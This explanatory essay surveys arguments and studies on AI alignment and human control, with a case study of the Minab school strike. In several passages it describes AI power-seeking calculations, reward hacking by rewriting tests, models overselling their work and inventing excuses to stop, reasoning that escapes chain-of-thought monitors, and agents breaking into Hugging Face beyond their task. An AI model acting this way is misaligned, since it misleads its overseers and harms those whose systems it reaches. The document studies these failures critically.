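Carlsmith breaks down a system's choice about seizing power into how much it wants the power, how content it is without it, how much it dislikes failing, and how averse it is to the act itself. Invented numbers show how these interact. Suppose that success would be worth 10 to the system, over and above the best it could do by obeying. Failure would cost it 20, and its aversion to seizing power counts for 5. If its chance of success is *p*, it will make the attempt when

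10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) − 5 > 0

which means when *p* is more than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. A system with a 10 per cent chance will obey. One with the same aims and a 99 per cent chance will not.

Years of good behaviour from weak systems are therefore poor evidence of how strong ones will behave, even if their aims never change. But if a system's aversion to seizing power counts for more than 10, it will never make the attempt, however powerful it becomes and however sure it is of success. A cleverer system could still find a plan to which the aversion doesn't apply.

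The first four steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument require little power from an AI, and flattery already illustrates them, but the last step depends almost completely on power. Carlsmith thinks they assume a system so dominant that it would lose nothing by taking over, so even a faint wish for more resources would be enough reason to do it. He adds that, by the same reasoning, an AI with perfect human values would also have reason to take control, though it would do something better with it.

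Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could raise a system's abilities in stages, and test and retrain it at each stage before giving it dangerous opportunities. His answer is most convincing for systems that people can still check. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on systems that are cleverer than people and have strange motives, and hopes that less powerful AI will help to find an alternative first.

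### Preferences that nobody chose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs that current models have aims of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 models to choose the event they would prefer from each of many pairs, presenting each pair in both orders.

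If a model prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it should prefer *x* to *z*. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the three choices would break this rule a quarter of the time, because 2 of the 8 possible results go round in a circle. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues could therefore describe a model's choices fairly well by giving each event a value μ and an uncertainty σ, so that

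chance of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns a gap in value into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a gap as large as the combined uncertainty gives 84 per cent. Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest value more than 60 per cent of the time.

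Some of the preferences were disturbing. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, as Bostrom's argument would suggest. However, Mazeika and colleagues did not find that the models actively resisted such changes.

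The figure of ten lives to one may exaggerate how strongly the model felt. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting the value of saving *N* lives to a curve:

value = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *a* measures how much the number of lives matters, and *b* depends on whose lives they are. If *a* is the same for both countries, ten American lives equal one Japanese life when *b* is 2.3*a* higher for Japanese lives. If *a* is only 0.1 and the combined uncertainty is 1, that gap is 0.23, and the model would choose a Japanese life over an American one only 59 per cent of the time. A mild preference would therefore produce the same alarming ratio if the number of lives barely affected the model's choices. The "A" and "B" labels may also have affected the answers, as such labels did in Oh and Demberg's tests.

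The study is stronger evidence that models have consistent preferences than that those preferences are foreign. Larger models had more similar values, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in the models' training text. GPT-4o also valued payments less the longer they were delayed, along the same kind of curve that people tend to follow. The relative value GPT-4o placed on Japanese and American lives could also have come from patterns in what people write, even though nobody at OpenAI chose it.

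### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A system that pursued a foreign aim would go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' mistakes are like this and how far they are merely erratic. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average.

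Suppose two models each answer a four-option question ten times, and each picks the right answer, A, four times. If each answer is written as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the other three, a wrong answer differs from the right one by 1 in two places, for an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Six wrong answers in ten give each model an average error of 1.2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A, B, C, D | 4, 6, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 2, 2 |
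| Bias² | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.48 |
| Variance (the rest of 1.2) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Inconsistent share of error | 40% | 60% |

Model 1 looks as though it believes B, or wants people to. Model 2 looks confused.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the inconsistent share became. When the researchers divided the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half, the two were about equally accurate, but the longer half was much more inconsistent, so the increase was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

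Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the share of a model's error that is inconsistent reveals little about danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever makes a mistake, even though nearly all its error is inconsistent. Such a model could pursue a bad aim very effectively. A researcher on the "Hot Mess" paper agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that even the result about length may come from the questions, because a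 long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one.

The tasks also had agreed right answers, so they were poorly suited to detecting a foreign aim. Hägele and colleagues concede that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Norbert Wiener raised the same worry about badly stated goals long before.

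These results don't conflict with the consistent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model can have consistent preferences and still make mistakes when acting on them. The two studies also tested models differently. Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single letter, whereas Hägele and colleagues let models reason at length.

Averaging many attempts reduces variance but does not change bias. If someone averaged ten answers from Model 2, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.072, and the inconsistent share from 60 to 13 per cent. Answers to exam questions are easy to average, but an agent cannot average actions it can't undo, such as deleting a company's records.

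### Reward hacking and excuses

Reward hacking happens when a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, as some of Krenn's detector designs did. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests could rewrite the tests so that they pass. That aim is easy to describe, but no programmer who wanted working software would share it.

An AI that merely wants a high score may be less dangerous than it sounds. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers could give such a model a high score as long as it behaves safely. This would not work if the model wanted to secure its scores far into the future, since it would then have the same reason to seek control as an AI bent on making paperclips.

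A subtler possibility is that a model keeps its inherited values in words but learns to interpret them conveniently. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz summarises an essay in which Jakub Pachocki distinguishes training models towards goals from improving how they generalise from pretraining data. The first could undermine the second. Suppose that in 10 per cent of attempts a model persuades itself that a difficult check is unnecessary, and that it then always gets the reward. When it does the check, it gets the reward half the time. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its success rate and rescales the total to 100 per cent, after five rounds the model will skip the check in

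0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵) = 78 per cent

of attempts. Nobody rewarded the excuse for being an excuse. It spread because it came before success.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work and inventing nonsensical reasons for stopping before finishing a task. The essay is based mostly on one researcher's experience, and he says the way he uses the models probably makes these problems more common or easier to see. He also finds it hard to tell whether the models believe their excuses. The observations fit the worry about training, but the models could also have learned to make excuses from the many examples in human text.

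Researchers could test whether a model is rationalising or simply mistaken by asking it to judge the same excuse twice, once when accepting it would let the model stop work and once when another agent had offered it. A model that is simply mistaken should accept the excuse about equally often both times. If it accepts the excuse mainly when that saves it work, it has learned to rationalise. Running the test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training caused the behaviour.

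## What each claim implies for human control

Developers usually start by reading a model's chain of thought to check whether it is rationalizing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind*, an essay the company published on 6 September 2026, that this check is becoming less reliable. He accepts much of the incomprehensibility claim and concludes that it should limit how fast companies build AI.

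### Pachocki on an intellect that people do not fully understand

Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed". The trained system can work with abstract concepts and simulate parts of human behaviour. Researchers can pick out small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but he thinks its overall action can't be described in a way people could fully understand. He regards OpenAI's largest training runs as experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them and get harder to interpret as models become more capable.

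He distinguishes two things developers might mean by alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal it was given. Value alignment is whether it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or contradictory, or when it believes nobody is watching. The attack on Hugging Face showed how value alignment can fail. OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but they did other things outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Most people who understood the reason for the rule would have seen that it also applied to breaking into another company's computers.

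OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of when such lessons carry over to new situations. Pachocki therefore thinks that testing the results of training is arguably even more important at present than the training methods. The company's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, or checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. This depends on developers rewarding only the results of the reasoning and never the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to police it.

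Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this method less than before. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining lets them do more without writing out any reasoning. He hopes researchers can improve monitoring, for example by combining what a model writes with readings of its internal activity, but he expects progress in AI to depend more and more on how far people can trust their monitoring.

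He proposes that companies scale up AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows. He wants governments to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into "widely mandated safety bars", which independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Much of the confidence would have to come from the monitoring, and alert counts can mislead. Suppose one model's reasoning reveals 90 per cent of its bad plans, and monitors flag 9 of them in a month. The model has made about 10 bad plans. If its successor's reasoning reveals only 30 per cent and monitors flag 6, the successor has made about 20. Alerts have fallen by a third while bad plans have doubled, so a company that only counted alerts would become more confident when it should become less so. Auditors would also need to know what share of bad plans the monitors miss. They could estimate this by testing the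 monitors on models that researchers had trained to misbehave, though other models might misbehave in ways that are harder to spot.

### Remedies for systems that people cannot understand

Interpretability would address the problem directly by letting people see what a model is doing, regardless of what it writes. But Lindsey and colleagues could only partly explain the model's behavior, and only on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpretability is also better at finding a known warning sign than at showing that nothing is wrong.

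People don't need to understand a technology's logic if they can check its output, as they can with a proof or machine-checked software. Checking the output doesn't help with a plan whose results will take five years to appear, or with advice whose quality people disagree about.

Narrower permissions limit the damage an AI system can do, whatever the reason for its actions. A shop could let an agent look up customers' orders but not issue refunds. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, and if its owner makes up for this by approving its actions one at a time, the approvals may become a formality. A supervisor who receives 600 requests in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. Restrictions also work only if the agent can't bypass them, and Pachocki expects agents to be able to get into all but the most secure computer systems.

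Slower development would give researchers time to improve all these methods, but would not itself produce knowledge. A company that slows down alone may also fall behind its competitors, as in the racing game. Pachocki promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he also writes that the company directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. If these commitments conflict, nobody outside OpenAI can be sure which it will keep.

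### Remedies for systems that reflect people

The reflection claim draws attention to the people who collect an AI system's data, choose its target and decide where to use it. They can sometimes correct a fault without knowing much about how the system works, as when the makers of the hospital software stopped treating cost as the only measure of need.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example of misleading data. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, which made it less useful as a warning.

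Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people can control. They argue that a technology has most of its effects when organisations adopt it, which takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged whole factories around them. Slow adoption would leave time to adapt methods people already use with other dangerous technologies, including audits, fail-safes and strict limits on what each program can access. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

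They put less faith in making the model itself safe, because whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They also expect companies to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so most of the dangerous faults would show up early.

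This last expectation now looks too optimistic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious damage from a test environment, before anyone had decided to trust them with important work. OpenAI's research staff also reorganised their work around agents in months, though people who build AI are bound to adopt it faster than hospitals or law firms. Many of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as strict limits on what a program can access, are useful whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an alien mind.

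The claim that technology reflects human flaws also supports making a named person responsible for each system, with the power to stop it, and giving the people it affects a say in its purpose. Their say matters most when no calculation can settle a choice, such as whether to create jobs or feed families this winter. But neither measure will catch a fault that nobody expects, such as the chatbots' tendency to answer "no". And a named person can take responsibility for a system only if they understand it well enough to know when to stop it.

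People can also refuse to let AI be used for some purposes. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces, after its employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the data company Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards, and that the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. A determined customer can usually find another supplier when one refuses, so such limits generally need the force of law.

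### European rules on oversight and explanation

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules of this sort for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, lending and policing. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

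Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The right to an explanation covers only the listed uses, so it will probably have little practical force before 2 December 2027.

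Even then, the explanation may reveal less than it seems to. In Cappelen and Dever's bank example, nobody knows what criterion the lending program uses. The bank could still truthfully tell a customer that the program had rated her a poor risk, that the rating decided the matter and that she had reported large debts. If a language model had produced the rating and the bank asked it to explain, the bank might get a plausible story, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. The right is still worth having, because a customer who learns that the bank counted somebody else's debts as hers can get the mistake corrected.

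The Act does not apply to military AI, where poor oversight can cost the most lives.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the deaths at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 182, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning strikes. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes.

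The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters and agree on many points. CNN's sources said two initial reviews had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. Military planners had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noted as early as 2019 that it seemed to have become a school, but he used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a report in the Los Angeles Times, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry.

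Senior officers also bypassed more general warnings in the databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

AI's part is much less certain. Press reports list over-reliance on AI among the causes, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame the people who gather and analyse intelligence. A fixed site like this would probably have come from a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Palantir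 says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing made public so far contradicts it. Software that works as intended can still treat a school as a naval base if the database lists it as one.

Someone who began from the incomprehensibility claim would have wanted to know how the software ranked its targets, and to slow the process until people could follow it. Knowing how the ranking worked would probably not have saved the school, because even a perfect explanation could have led back to the words "naval base" in an old record, but more time might have saved it. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, and twenty teams would have about 29 minutes. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, says that putting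 speed and scale first leaves very little time for meaningful verification. But time helps only if people use it to check, and at Minab commanders went ahead despite warnings they already had.

The reflection claim would have led people to connect the databases, make somebody answerable for each entry and require a good reason for overriding a warning. The Pentagon would have been familiar with most of this. Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Researchers who had studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department scrapped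 the policies and eliminated the posts.

The public evidence so far fits the reflection claim better. A stale record, a note that went to the wrong place and officers in a hurry are all ordinary human failures. Crootof's article also contains an example that fits the other claim. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. No human guard would have been fooled, so the system must have relied on something other than what a person looks for. Nobody has reported anything like this at Minab.

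Even so, AI may have made the human failures more deadly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI targeting systems amplify existing failures and build them into the institution. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 per cent of the entries on a target list are out of date. If planners put forward 100 targets a day and careful reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, one mistaken strike gets through every five days. If software lets the planners put forward 1,000 targets a day and hurried reviewers catch only 40 per cent, six get through every day. Mistaken strikes become thirty times as frequent, even though the list is no worse and the software has made no mistakes.

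Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor cites the disaster as one that involved no AI and that investigators blamed on human error. Crootof considers automation bias a primary cause, because the ship's combat system had labeled the airliner a fighter jet and the crew trusted that label over contradictory data. Both descriptions are accurate, since the crew made the decision and the wrong label made that mistake easier to make.

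Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk depends on whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not on whether a person or a machine decides. By that standard, the response to Minab has been poor. CNN reported that by early July the military had not begun a standard third review by intelligence analysts. Only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from the people involved, even though other commanders were still ordering strikes. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third review. In July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) demanded the complete investigation. In another letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Tim Kaine asked why the site had stayed on the target list for years after an intelligence warning and after public data clearly showed it was a school.

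It is also unclear whether anyone will be held accountable for the deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. But Crootof explains that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless somebody acted wilfully, and that victims of an accident have no legal right to compensation. Naming a responsible person therefore changes little if the law excuses that person. Crootof proposes creating a right to compensation, partly to give armed forces a reason to avoid further accidents.

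### Where the remedies conflict

Minab shows that the two claims can lead to opposite recommendations. Using more AI might have been the quickest way to fix the human failures. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, and some targeting experts want software that automatically compares targets with services such as Google Maps. Someone who distrusts systems that people cannot follow would prefer to remove AI from targeting.

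The conflict is smaller if people distinguish between an AI system that proposes targets and one that flags possible mistakes in them. If the second kind raises a needless alarm, an analyst wastes an hour. If it misses a school, no one is worse off than without the system, so long as people don't start treating the lack of an alarm as proof that a target is legitimate. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

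The conflict over openness is harder to resolve. People who think AI carries its makers' values want outsiders to be able to examine as much of it as possible. But OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from users to keep that reasoning informative. If millions of customers read it, some would complain about rude or alarming passages, and the company would be tempted to train the model to write more acceptable ones, which would make the reasoning less revealing. Letting independent auditors read it in confidence would be a reasonable compromise, though the public would have to trust their findings.

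There is a similar conflict over who should be allowed to build AI. Mandatory safety standards like those Pachocki wants would be easiest to enforce if only a few companies could train the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that try to keep AI in a few hands, and would rather make society resilient by strengthening defences wherever AI could do harm. Pachocki also worries about concentration, and warns that a few people with a large computer will be able to do what used to take thousands of experts. Rules that protect people from an AI system could therefore also make them more vulnerable to its owners.

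### Zhao Tingyang on giving AI human values

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI should have human values. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks giving it human values would be a terrible mistake. His views on superintelligence are well enough known that Ding devoted a newsletter, *The Bostrom of China?*, to translating one of his essays.

Zhao (2019) argued that the danger of AI lies in self-consciousness rather than ability, because a system that could reflect on its own rules could replace them. He thought AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, which he saw as the basis of all hostility. He went further in a June 2025 talk at Tsinghua University, saying in a translated passage that nfultz (2026) posted online that trying to align AI with human nature and values risks "human species suicide". He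 says that people are selfish, greedy and cruel, that almost every religion tells them to restrain their desires, and that an AI system that imitated them could become as dangerous as they are.

Zhao's argument can be set out like this:

1. All hostility comes from human desires and values.
2. AI does not have these desires and values to begin with.
3. Aligning AI with people would give it these desires and values.
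4. So alignment could create an enemy where there was none.

Even if the first step is true, keeping human desires out of AI would not make it safe. Wiener's bottle factory example shows that a system can be dangerous without being hostile.

The second step does not describe language models, which learn about greed and cruelty from human text during pretraining, before anyone tries to align them. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on flawed code, it began to act like a villain, probably one it could already portray. Developers who gave up on alignment would have a network that could portray both saints and murderers, with nothing to make it favour the saints.

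One objection to the third step is that people value many things they fail to live up to. The religions Zhao mentions are human creations too, so the restraint he admires is as human as the greed. Pachocki wants AI to act with "honesty and integrity, and love for humanity", rather than copy the average person. Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories about AI suggests that developers can favour one part of human culture over another.

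Zhao could answer that someone has to do the choosing, and that whoever does it is as flawed as everyone else. Raters who meant to reward good advice ended up rewarding flattery. This is the strongest part of his case, and it is a stronger objection to training AI to match what people choose, which will reproduce their weaknesses. Training AI on principles that people would defend after reflection has a better chance of leaving some of those weaknesses out. But people disagree about the principles too, and no one can reliably tell whether a model has learned a principle or only how to sound as if it had.

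Some people would avoid the problem by building AI that has few values of its own and does what it is told. Joe Carlsmith's proposal leans this way. The flaws would then come from whoever gives the instructions. The officers who bypassed the warnings about stale intelligence, for example, had full control over their tools. Chatham House's *Combining AI's Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019) predicts that AI will become less comprehensible instead of more human, and also warns about the people who will use it.

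Others want AI, or the companies that make it, to be able to refuse. Shortly before the war, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Crootof sides with Anthropic but does not think the public should depend on private companies for this protection. Nobody elected them, and most military contractors have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

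A system that could refuse to help, but could not act against the people in charge of it, would guard against some failures of both kinds. If it refused wrongly, people could still do the job themselves. Suppose targeting software withheld any site whose latest image was more than a year old until a named officer signed for it. An officer in a hurry might still sign, but he would have to look at the date first, and investigators would know whom to ask. Nobody would need to understand how the software works or agree on human values to apply this rule. But it would not stop an AI system clever enough to get around its restrictions, the danger that worries Pachocki most.

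### Government positions in late 2026

Britain has called for human control most directly. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham wanted all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses and the disclosure of risks and incidents. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI.

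A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng. The same month, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

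These statements mostly respond to the incomprehensibility claim, since they concern systems that might escape human control. Humans were already in charge at Minab, so promises to keep them in charge would not have changed much there. Independent checks and the disclosure of incidents might have made more difference, if governments accepted them for their armed forces. The United States is moving the other way. O'Connor reports that Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, and that in March the admiral commanding US forces in the region praised AI for helping leaders make decisions faster than the enemy can react.

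No agreement yet contains anything like the mandatory safety bars Pachocki proposed. The closest is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed it. The Next Web reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.
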